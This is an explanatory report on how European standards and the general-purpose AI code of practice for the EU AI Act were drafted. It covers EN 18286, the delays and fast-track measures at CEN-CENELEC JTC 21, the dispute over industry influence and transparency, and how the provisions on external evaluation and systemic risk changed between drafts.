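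Another criterion in the checklist is that requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. This doesn't fit EN 18286 well, because Article 17 is about how a company organises itself, and the enquiry draft had whole clauses on resources and competence. The Commission must have applied the criterion flexibly.

The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates to 14 October 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox confirms in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard cited for the AI Act and gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

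| Date | Step for EN 18286 |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Approval of the project |
| June 2025 | Internal committee ballot |
| 14 October 2025 | Unanimous agreement in the working group |
| 30 October 2025 – 22 January 2026 | Public enquiry |
| 11 June 2026 | Close of the Formal Vote |
| 12 July 2026 | Adoption by CEN and CENELEC |
| 14 October 2026 | Citation in the Official Journal |

The process took about two years, which is quick for a European standard. Such standards normally take three to five years, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022). But the work ended almost three and a half years after the Commission's first request.

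A member state or the European Parliament may formally object that a cited standard does not fully satisfy the law, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Text drafted by a consortium faces no comparable outside check.

#### What a company has to do

EN 18286 is a standard for organisations, and its draft defined quality as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. The hiring company would have to identify the rules that apply to it, assign responsibilities, control its suppliers and document its work from design to retirement. After release, it would have to monitor the program, handle changes and report serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights an AI system may affect, but it is informative, so a company can follow the standard without consulting them in the way it describes.

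The standard requires a process for verification and validation but does not set a maximum error rate for the program. Other standards in the series are meant to cover accuracy, data and risk management in detail. After the first citation, the company can show that it manages quality as the law requires, but it has no harmonised standard for showing that its program is accurate enough to use.

### Why the standards were late

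In its 2022 plan, JTC 21 expected to need the AI Act standards by the end of 2024, but it also estimated that developing standards would take three to five years, which made that date unlikely. The Commission's first request set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC told the Commission in September 2024 that the work was significantly delayed, and in April 2025 they told Euronews (2025) that it would continue into 2026.

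The committee's secretariat said the standards were delayed because they were complex and the first of their kind, agreement took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. Commission officials mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations could be true, since a large committee can still lack people who know how to turn a legal duty into a test.

The workload was also heavy. In March 2025, the committee issued a health and safety paper with tips for experts suffering from stress, according to the April edition of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In late 2025, the risk management group was still dealing with more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions on a single draft.

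In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials had reviewed every draft against the checklist. They found problems with the level of detail, the structure and scope of individual standards, and how the standards fitted together. The Commission believed the review helped the experts by showing them what was missing. It probably also added to their work in the short term, since changing the scope of one standard affects others that rely on it.

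Later reviews had a similar effect. In late 2025, the Commission judged that the cybersecurity draft did not yet meet the conditions for a harmonised standard, and the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. The Commission also told the committee that it would assess every requested standard before the public enquiry. Finding legal problems early should prevent a standard from failing after years of work. But by the time the public sees a draft, the drafters have already adapted it to the Commission's views, so an outsider who disagrees has less chance of changing it.

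### The exceptional measures of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC responded to the delay by changing the procedure. Their technical boards, which oversee all of their committees, began on 30 September 2025 by postponing new JTC 21 projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry and the working groups had resolved the comments.

At a joint meeting on 14–16 October, the boards adopted two further measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* and the November edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) together show how they altered the usual steps:

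| Step | Usual procedure | October 2025 measure |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A working group writes the text | A small group of already active experts finishes six of the most delayed drafts |
| Working group review | The group settles the text before enquiry | For those six drafts, the group receives the text "for information and final comments" |
| Public enquiry | Open to all national members and stakeholders | No change |
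| Changes after the enquiry | The group revises the text before the Formal Vote | If the Formal Vote is skipped, comments wait for the next version |
| Formal Vote | National bodies vote a second time | Direct publication is allowed if the enquiry vote is positive |

A month later, the committee also adopted a calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments.

Skipping the Formal Vote makes the biggest difference to outsiders. Suppose a consumer group notices that the hiring company could pass an accuracy test by using only applicants who resemble its current staff. The working group could usually close this loophole after the enquiry, but under the shorter procedure a positive vote would send the draft to publication with the loophole still in it. The consumer group would therefore have to persuade enough countries to reject the whole draft. The Commission might catch the problem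 in its own assessment, but that focuses on whether a text matches the law. The EU-funded organisations would also lose their second chance to comment and submit an opinion to voters.

The drafting groups shift influence to the few members who settle the wording, leaving the rest of the working group to comment on it afterwards. Choosing experts who are already active saves time because they know the text, but it also favours well-funded participants.

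ETUC reported that some experts in the working groups objected, but did not name them or give their reasons. The chair of JTC 21 responded with an implementation plan that, according to ETUC, took the concerns into account. CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the EU-funded organisations and would keep the enquiry open to everyone. They also promised that JTC 21 would start preparing the next version of a standard immediately after publication. The new version would eventually correct mistakes, but until then companies could claim a presumption of conformity under the flawed one if the Commission had cited it.

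EN 18286 was affected less than it might have been. Its working group had already agreed on a text, and CEN and CENELEC held a Formal Vote even though the new rule would have allowed them to skip it after a positive enquiry. The vote closed 20 weeks after the enquiry, so skipping it could have saved a few months at most.

### The other standards and the fallback

By early December 2026, EN 18286 appeared to be the only harmonised standard in force for the AI Act, so companies had a presumption of conformity for only one of the ten requested subjects. According to a Luxembourg government fact sheet on Portail Qualité, JTC 21 had published 18 standards and had 35 under development. Most of the 18 fall outside the Commission's request, and some are only technical reports.

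Several of the requested standards had fallen behind their late-2025 schedule. The drafters of the risk management standard hoped to finish a draft that December, but the 2026 fact sheet still listed it as under development. The first part of a standard on trustworthiness, which includes logging, was due to enter enquiry in January 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) lists a Slovenian edition of that draft dated 1 July. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) shows that the cybersecurity draft reached the same stage on the same date. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to make the standards available by the end of 2026, but these drafts could probably meet that date only by skipping the Formal Vote.

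A forthcoming technical report will show companies that want to prepare how the standards fit together. It will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity, according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*.

If the standards fail, Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications", technical requirements that it writes itself and that also give a presumption of conformity. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that it had no plans to adopt them but would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. It might issue guidance to fill gaps in the meantime. Common specifications would free the Commission from waiting for a private committee, but it would then need to supply the technical expertise that it believes the committee lacks.

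Instead of replacing the standards, the EU gave the drafters more time. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to tie their start to the availability of standards and other support. Legislators chose fixed dates in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* gives the new deadlines:

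- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and law enforcement.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

The first deadline is 16 months later than the original one, which weakens the case for skipping a vote to save a few months. The postponement also shows that slow drafting can benefit companies that would prefer not to have the rules, even if they did nothing to cause the delay. The shortage of experienced drafters explains much of it.

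Some systems could benefit from the delay well after the new deadlines. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the rules will apply to systems in service before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the hiring company releases its program in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes, it may never have to meet the requirements that the standards were written to explain.

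## The dispute over who writes the European AI standards

JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, has to settle questions that are only partly technical. For example, the AI Act requires the remaining risk in a high-risk system to be "acceptable", but doesn't specify how much more often a hiring program may reject older applicants than equally qualified younger ones. The drafters can set a limit, or they can describe a procedure and let each company choose its own limit. Either choice affects people's rights, and companies can legally rely on the standard once the Commission has cited it.

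In *Bias baked in* (January 2025), Corporate Europe Observatory accused large technology companies of using the committee to write weak rules for their own products. The group investigates corporate lobbying in the EU and campaigns against it. It later took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

### Two counts of one committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added others whom LinkedIn posts clearly described as participants, and a few more from sources such as conference biographies. Of the 143 people it found, 54 represented corporations and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent of the total. Another 23 (16 per cent) came from academia and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) came from civil society. The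 remaining 29 (20 per cent) belonged to none of these groups.

On 14 March 2025 the committee's Inclusiveness task group launched its own questionnaire on members' nationality, gender and the interests they represent. The European Commission reported in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It did not give the exact share or say how many people had answered.

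| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Committee questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in January 2025 | Launched on 14 March 2025 |
| Method | Searches of LinkedIn and other public pages | Members' own answers |
| People covered | 143 | Not public |
| Main result | 55% companies and consultancies, 16% academia and think tanks, 9% civil society | More than half civil society, public authorities, academics and independents |
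| Access to the results | Public article, without members' names | Members-only platform |

Both results are hard to dismiss as propaganda. Corporate Europe Observatory criticizes industry, but it explained its method and admitted the method's limits. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which leads the task group, has no obvious reason to understate the number of company experts.

The two counts may describe much the same people. A self-employed expert who advises technology companies could reasonably answer "independent", while Corporate Europe Observatory would probably have put that person under consultancies. If all 24 consultants in its sample moved out of the business group, the business share would fall from 55 to 38 per cent. That is an extreme case, since some of the 24 work for Deloitte and Ernst & Young and would hardly call themselves independent, but it shows that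 the business majority can depend on how consultants are classified. Knowing who pays each consultant would help more in judging industry influence than a better label would.

The share from companies and consultancies is also uncertain because the LinkedIn search did not find every expert. The European Commission said in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that more than 200 experts were registered. If there were exactly 200, the search missed 57 of them, and the share would be 39 per cent if none of those 57 came from companies or consultancies and 68 per cent if they all did.

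Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention the committee online. But consultants probably had more reason to mention it than civil servants did, because advertising their committee work can win them clients. The questionnaire results could be similarly skewed if people who care about diversity were more likely to respond.

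In its January 2025 response, the Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". The committee launched its questionnaire only two months later. Its membership could have changed in that time, but different definitions seem a likelier explanation for the questionnaire's opposite result.

Even a perfect count would treat an expert who never reads a draft the same as the editor who writes it. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people there followed the work and at most five wrote standards. Five active company experts could therefore shape a text even if they were a small minority of the group.

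### How experts describe the drafting

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standardisation to find out who writes the standards. The group chose the interviewees and several spoke anonymously, so the results are not a survey of the committee. One named interviewee, the committee's chair Sebastian Hallensleben, said that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit participants, even when the non-profits mobilise everything they can.

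Large companies have an advantage because they can join several national delegations. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, explained that a company can join the national standards body in each country where it has a branch. An anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries making very similar points, which looked like consensus until it emerged that they had the same line manager. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that a company in Google's position would do best to send its strongest people to Germany and France. That strategy fits the voting rules, which give countries with large populations more weight.

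Drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, according to Shrishak, and a company can also save the drafters work by submitting its existing internal policy on the subject. The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. A civil society expert who wants a different approach has to write one from scratch or amend the company's text.

The national committees decide how their countries vote, so they deserve more attention than they get in either head count. A few publish their membership. In France, industry held more than half the places and civil society 4 per cent. The British committee had 89 members, two of them from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry, and Philips branches outnumbered civil society organisations. Civil society's share was lower on the French and British committees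 than in the LinkedIn sample of JTC 21.

Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee has agreed, so they can't simply substitute their employer's view, but they can still influence how others receive that position. One expert said a delegate could abstain in a way that led everyone else to object, or ask for clarification at a useful moment.

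The group also criticised the committee for meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024 and accepting Amazon's sponsorship for a meeting in Turin that November. The Commission replied that the national host chooses the venue and that a university hosted the meeting after Dublin. Who employs the head of a delegation probably matters more than who owns the venue.

A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001 at the international AI subcommittee and also edited the corresponding European quality management standard for JTC 21. An expert who sat on both committees described a "big push" from large US technology companies to use the international text in Europe. The dispute delayed the start of the European work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that companies welcomed such delays because they preferred decisions to be made at the international level, though none could prove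 that motive.

Some companies wanted ISO/IEC 42001, but a JTC 21 working group wrote EN 18286 instead. The group's convenor came from Small Business Standards (SBS), an EU-funded organisation that represents small firms. Large companies could therefore delay the work and supply its starting point, but they could not secure a result that conflicted with the Commission's reading of the law.

Small firms have their own reasons to worry about the delay and the content of the standards. They depend more than large firms on a finished standard for guidance on how to comply, since few have the resources to develop their own compliance method and defend it to the authorities. Shrishak argued that alignment with international standards mostly helps companies that sell in many jurisdictions. A start-up that sells only in Europe gains less from it.

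The Commission defends industry's large role by arguing that turning a legal duty into a technical specification requires people who know how AI systems work, and that companies are the main users of the finished standards. These are reasons to include companies, but not to let one company speak through several delegations without the other experts knowing.

### What the committee keeps confidential

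Outsiders can't check most of these claims. CEN and CENELEC's internal regulations state that working documents should not leave the bodies that cooperate in the work. Members can read the minutes and a list of participants on an online platform. The list gives each expert's contact details and the national body that appointed them, but not their employer. A work email address might reveal the employer, but a self-employed consultant's address would not identify their clients, whom consultants do not have to declare publicly.

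The code of conduct adds a personal duty of secrecy. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted it as a promise to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The fuller wording in the European Commission's reply is narrower. It applies when someone uses meeting information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. In effect, participants can repeat what they heard if they do not say who said it, but they may understand the rule more broadly. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that the confidentiality rules prevented any discussion of who was on the committee.

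The Commission cited personal data protection and copyright as reasons for withholding minutes and membership lists from the public. It added that anyone interested could apply to join through a national body. That can be slow, and the same non-profit expert waited nine months for access to documents. The French, British and Dutch bodies already publish information about who sits on their AI committees, which weakens the privacy argument.

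The argument for withholding individual statements is stronger. Engineers may be more willing to admit a product's weakness, or to disagree with their employer, if no one will quote them by name. But CEN and CENELEC could withhold these remarks and still publish a list of members with their employers and clients.

CEN and CENELEC say they have done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards. They point to a website, a LinkedIn group and ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. In autumn 2024 Hallensleben also published an overview of several dozen projects, a step he called highly unusual for a standards committee. Outsiders can learn from these sources which standards are coming, but not who proposed or removed a clause.

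### Whether a draft is already law

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that secrecy is unlawful as well as undesirable. It relies on the Court of Justice's rulings in *James Elliott Construction*, on the Commission's duty to monitor drafting, and *Public.Resource.Org*, on the public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards.

The group applies these rulings to the drafting process as well as the finished text. It argues that if harmonised standards are law, their drafting should follow the EU's principles of openness and accountability, and the Commission should enforce those principles because of its central role. The public interest would then also cover the drafters' affiliations, especially where a standard affects fundamental rights.

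The Commission replied that a draft does not form part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. Minutes, agendas and experts' contributions never acquire legal effect. EU rules on access to documents protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission concluded that it must refuse access because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

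This is a plausible reading of *Public.Resource.Org*, since the Court based public access on the legal effects of the standards. But it provides transparency only when the public can no longer change the text. The European Parliament debates and amends bills in public, even though bills aren't law either. The public enquiry partly answers this objection because anyone in a member country can comment on the draft. But commenters still can't see which alternatives the drafters rejected beforehand or whose proposals they accepted.

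Under the Commission's test, the text of EN 18286 has been part of EU law since the standard was cited in October 2026, but the minutes of the group that wrote it remain confidential.

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on operational aspects. The Commission answered in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing the affiliations. But several of its officials could log in to the platform where CEN and CENELEC keep the minutes, so the Commission could follow the drafting while telling applicants it had nothing to disclose. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask the Commission to reconsider, though it could have.

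### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory filed its complaint on 16 July 2025, before it had an answer to that request. It asked the Commission to introduce rules like those for its own expert groups, which advise it on policy and legislation. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and do more to balance the interests represented.

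Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put thirteen questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including a list of members' names and affiliations. She noted that the Commission had earlier denied responsibility for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how they produced it, which she found difficult to reconcile with the Court's rulings.

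In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission said the complainant had quoted its earlier answer incompletely, and it accepted its monitoring role. But it rejected applying the expert group rules to JTC 21, arguing that they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that develop AI systems. It also warned that publishing the committee's documents or composition would first require an assessment of the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

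The objection about conflicts is sound, but it applies to only one of the rules. A committee can require members to disclose conflicts without excluding them, as standards bodies commonly do. The business argument is stronger for draft texts than for a list of employers, because drafts may compete with standards that national bodies sell, while nobody sells the list.

Anjinho seemed to agree that the question was still open. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had taken no position on access to agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked to meet by 16 June to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more transparency and how it would handle requests for such documents.

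Her decision of 25 November found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, had meaningfully reviewed their standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho nevertheless stressed that procedures for writing measures so important to EU law should be transparent. She encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the standards bodies' procedures more open, and made a series of suggestions for doing so. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), presented the outcome mainly as a request for more transparency.

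The finding clears the Commission, whose conduct was the subject of the inquiry. It does not establish that JTC 21's membership is fairly balanced, because the Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, not private standards bodies.

The suggestions are not binding, but EU institutions often follow them. Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026) gives a rate of 78 per cent. In this case, the Commission would also need CEN and CENELEC to cooperate. It could make disclosure a condition of its next standardisation request, which may come soon because the current one expires in February 2027. CEN and CENELEC could refuse the request, but they would risk losing the work and the EU funding that supports it.

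### Seats and grants for other interests

Under its 2012 standardisation regulation, the EU already tries to correct the imbalance by funding the four stakeholder organisations that follow JTC 21. The sums in the table are yearly averages reported by the European Commission and cover each organisation's standards work in all industries, not just AI.

| Organisation | Interest | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
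|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on operational aspects |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mainly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the Inclusiveness task group |

The grants total about €4.2 million a year. An EU evaluation published in June 2025 concluded that this funding offsets most of the organisations' costs. It also found that long procedures, the cost of taking part and the governance of the standards bodies still limit the organisations' contribution. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting feedback and attending meetings was a full-time job. ETUC's grant could pay for a few such jobs, but it has to cover all of ETUC's standards work.

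The grants have given their recipients influence in the working groups. The clearest example is SBS's convenorship, which put a small-business representative in charge of the discussions on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. Other civil society groups take part, including Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and 5Rights, which works on children's rights online. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had improved the protection of fundamental rights.

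The four funded organisations lose influence when countries vote, because they have no votes. A consumer expert might persuade a working group to limit the difference in rejection rates between older and younger applicants, but national bodies could then reject the draft because of that limit. ANEC could submit an opinion, but to do more it would need allies on enough national committees, and the French and British figures suggest it would find few consumer representatives there. More EU money for European organisations would not solve this problem unless some of it reached their national counterparts.

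SBS and ETUC proposed the Inclusiveness task group, which began work in January 2023. It meets monthly, and its members include civil society organisations, the Commission and a few industry representatives. Apart from the questionnaire, its most visible product is the newsletter, which lets outsiders follow the committee without a login. The group has also proposed ways to make the committee more inclusive, but only members can access the platform that holds these proposals and the questionnaire results.

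The Commission's High-Level Forum on European Standardisation brings different interests together to set priorities. ETUC reported that the Commission extended the forum's mandate for three years in September 2025. The forum doesn't write standards, so its members have little say over the wording of a fairness test.

### The October 2026 reform proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one. The EESC (2026), the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and civil society, reported that a Commission official had named three aims at a hearing in March: faster standards, shared responsibility between the Commission and the standards bodies, and a sustainable system that had broader participation and respected the Court's rulings on free access.

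The proposal would strengthen the duty of European and national bodies to ensure small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities can take part. Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene* describes the aim as effective participation and representation, along with new requirements on transparency and accountability. Extending the duty to national bodies is the most promising change because they hold the votes. Its value will depend on how the final law defines "effective", since a national body could invite a charity to every meeting even if the charity couldn't afford to send anyone.

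According to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026), national bodies would have to reduce what small firms pay to participate. A discount would help a start-up join, but the start-up would still lose the working time of an engineer who spends two years in meetings.

Free access would remove another cost. The Commission wants to put harmonised standards in dedicated online repositories, which would turn the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling into a general rule. Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an* counts about 3,650 harmonised standards among some 27,000 European standards. A job applicant's lawyer could then read the quality management standard that a hiring company claims to follow, instead of having to buy a copy from a national body.

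These two measures would reduce the income national bodies get from selling standards and charging participation fees. If nobody replaced that money, the bodies might have less to spend on helping weaker participants, or might rely more on large companies that can sponsor meetings and supply staff. Harmonised standards are only about an eighth of the European total, but they may sell better than average because companies use them to comply with the law.

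Other parts of the proposal aim mainly at speed. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the Commission hopes to cut the average development time from six years to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission may write common specifications itself. Companies could also use interim outputs, released before a standard is complete, to support their claims of conformity. That would weaken the Commission's argument that drafts have no legal effect, and give the public a much stronger claim to know who wrote them.

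The Commission would also let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. These could include private consortia, depending on the conditions in the final law. Their expertise might be valuable in AI, where CEN and CENELEC have struggled to find enough experienced drafters. But a consortium may charge high fees or deny votes to nonprofits, as MLCommons does. The new participation duties would achieve little if urgent work could go to an organisation that did not have to follow them.

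Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank on open technology. SMEunited, an association of small businesses, warned in a sponsored article, EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), that the proposal could limit small firms' role to work that supports EU legislation. Most European standards are not harmonised, and small firms also want a say in those that affect their markets but not their legal duties. On 3 December, in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SMEunited, SBS and the European Builders Confederation supported the proposal's objectives but called for stronger representation for their members.

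Two years earlier, BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) had called for a deeper change. It recommended that EU product laws be detailed enough to leave standards bodies little discretion in interpreting them. It also recommended that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, examine whether a proposed law would delegate lawmaking to those bodies. Legislators would then decide, for example, how much unequal treatment a hiring program may produce, leaving engineers to decide how to measure it. The membership of JTC 21 would matter less, although the choice of measurement could still favour one side.

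The European Parliament and the Council must agree on the new regulation before it can take effect. JTC 21 is therefore likely to finish many of the standards for the AI Act under the 2012 rules. The promised second versions of those standards would be the first real chance to apply the new participation duties.

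## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: open drafting in several rounds

Harmonised standards for the AI Act cover high-risk systems such as hiring programs. A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. Developers of these models have a code of practice instead of harmonised standards. Independent experts wrote the code in 2024 and 2025 while nearly 1,000 participants commented on successive drafts. This process is the closest thing so far to a test of wide participation in writing rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

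### Why the code is not a standard

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act states these duties broadly, and the code supplies the detail. Article 55, for example, calls for testing under "standardised protocols and tools" without naming any.

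No standards body approved the code, and following it gives a company no presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) describes the code as a bridge until harmonised standards exist and warns that adherence would not be conclusive evidence of compliance. A company also has to sign the code, whereas it can follow a standard without declaring it.

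The code differs from a consortium's text mainly in that thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote it, rather than the participants. Participants could comment on the drafts and answer the chairs' polls in meetings, but they had no vote. The Commission's AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then decided whether the finished code was adequate.

### From the call for participants to the final text

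On 30 July 2024, the AI Office invited organisations and experts to take part in drafting the code, with a sign-up deadline of 25 August. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports nearly 1,000 participants. They included model providers, companies that build products on those models, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics. The AI Office seems to have admitted every eligible applicant, so no rule fixed any group's share. A separate consultation on what the code should contain received 427 submissions.

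The AI Office chose the chairs from experts who had answered a call for interest. It looked for expertise, experience and independence, which included having no financial interests. It also wanted a mix of genders and countries. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance. A third group dealt with risk assessment and a fourth with transparency and copyright.

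All participants met online for the first plenary on 30 September. Three rounds of drafting followed.

| Version | Published | Written comments closed | Time to comment | Meetings on the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November | 14 days | Working groups 18–21 November; plenary 22 November |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days, including Christmas | Working groups in the week of 13 January; provider workshops in the week of 20 January; plenary 27 January |
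| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March | 19 days | Working groups in the week of 17 March; provider workshops in the week of 24 March; plenary 28 March |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | – | – | – |

The three comment periods added up to 60 days, less than the twelve weeks that CEN and CENELEC allow for a single public enquiry. But holding three short rounds instead of one long one let participants see how the chairs had responded and object again. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second.

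The AI Office published every draft, but the chairs invited written feedback only from participants and official observers. A charity that first heard of the code when the November draft appeared could read the draft and write to the Commission, but it had missed the August deadline to join as a participant. The comment rounds were therefore less open than a CEN and CENELEC public enquiry.

Participants rated individual measures in the first draft on a feedback form. In the European Commission's *Provide your feedback to the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office told them that the final code should reflect the submissions "as far as possible". This gave the chairs a general aim but, unlike ANSI's rules, did not require a reply to each objector.

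The chairs explained many of their changes to everyone at once, in notes after most commitments in the second and third drafts. The notes describe what stakeholders had asked for and what the chairs did about it. They are more informative than anything NIST or MLCommons has promised its commenters, and they let readers follow individual provisions from draft to draft.

### How two provisions changed

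External evaluation and the list of systemic risks are good provisions to compare because firms and civil society groups disagreed about both. In external evaluation, people independent of the developer test a model. The list determines which risks every signatory has to assess.

| Version | External evaluation before release | Systemic risks on the main list |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts, such as the AI Office and third parties | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
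| Second draft | Required for a risk if the provider cannot show that the model adds nothing to the risk from models already on the market, or lacks the expertise to assess it | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight |
| Third draft | Required for every identified systemic risk, unless the model is safely derived from another or at least as safe as one already on the market | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
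| Final text | Required unless the model is comparably safe or the provider cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts | The same four as in the third draft |

#### External evaluation

The first draft provided for external audits, which the AI Act itself did not, as the technology news site The Decoder pointed out. The chairs left the most difficult points open and asked participants when outside testing would be appropriate and who would be qualified to do it.

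In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs reported that providers had argued that there were too few qualified evaluators and that a strict duty could become a system of official approval before release. Other stakeholders wanted mandatory testing. The chairs' compromise set out when a provider needed external assessors and allowed it to disagree with their conclusions, as long as it recorded the disagreement. A provider that searched in good faith and found no assessor could rely on its own tests and explain why.

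In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs reversed the default, so that a provider needed outsiders unless its model qualified for an exemption. They also made the conditions for claiming comparable safety much more specific. For instance, the model could not have additional abilities or score higher than the comparison model on tests of relevant capabilities. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing chatbot might meet these conditions, but a new model that was better than any other at finding software vulnerabilities would not.

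The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the third draft had considerably diluted the code's safeguards overall, but it welcomed this change because it would make it harder for providers to exempt themselves. Providers also gained, because the duty would not apply until November 2025, they could reject an assessor who would not protect confidential information, and the chairs made clear that the AI Office did not have to do the testing.

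The two sides continued to disagree about external assessment. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, written for the European think tank Interface, Soder and Oueslati (2025) called for external assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. They compared self-testing to companies writing and grading their own exams. The law firm Slaughter and May (2025) noted that some technology industry bodies still considered external assessments burdensome.

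The final rule gave each side part of what it wanted. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the rule kept both external evaluation as the default and the exemption for comparably safe models, which Soder and Oueslati had wanted to drop. Evaluators must have adequate access, which can include a model's internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, favours external testing.

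Firms had more visible success on evaluators' access to models after release. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access. In the third draft, the chairs dropped that term and allowed providers to offer access through an ordinary programming interface. But they also added free credits for researchers and access to models without certain safeguards. Evaluators would have to wait at most 30 days before publishing a finding, compared with the 60 suggested in the second draft.

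#### The list of systemic risks

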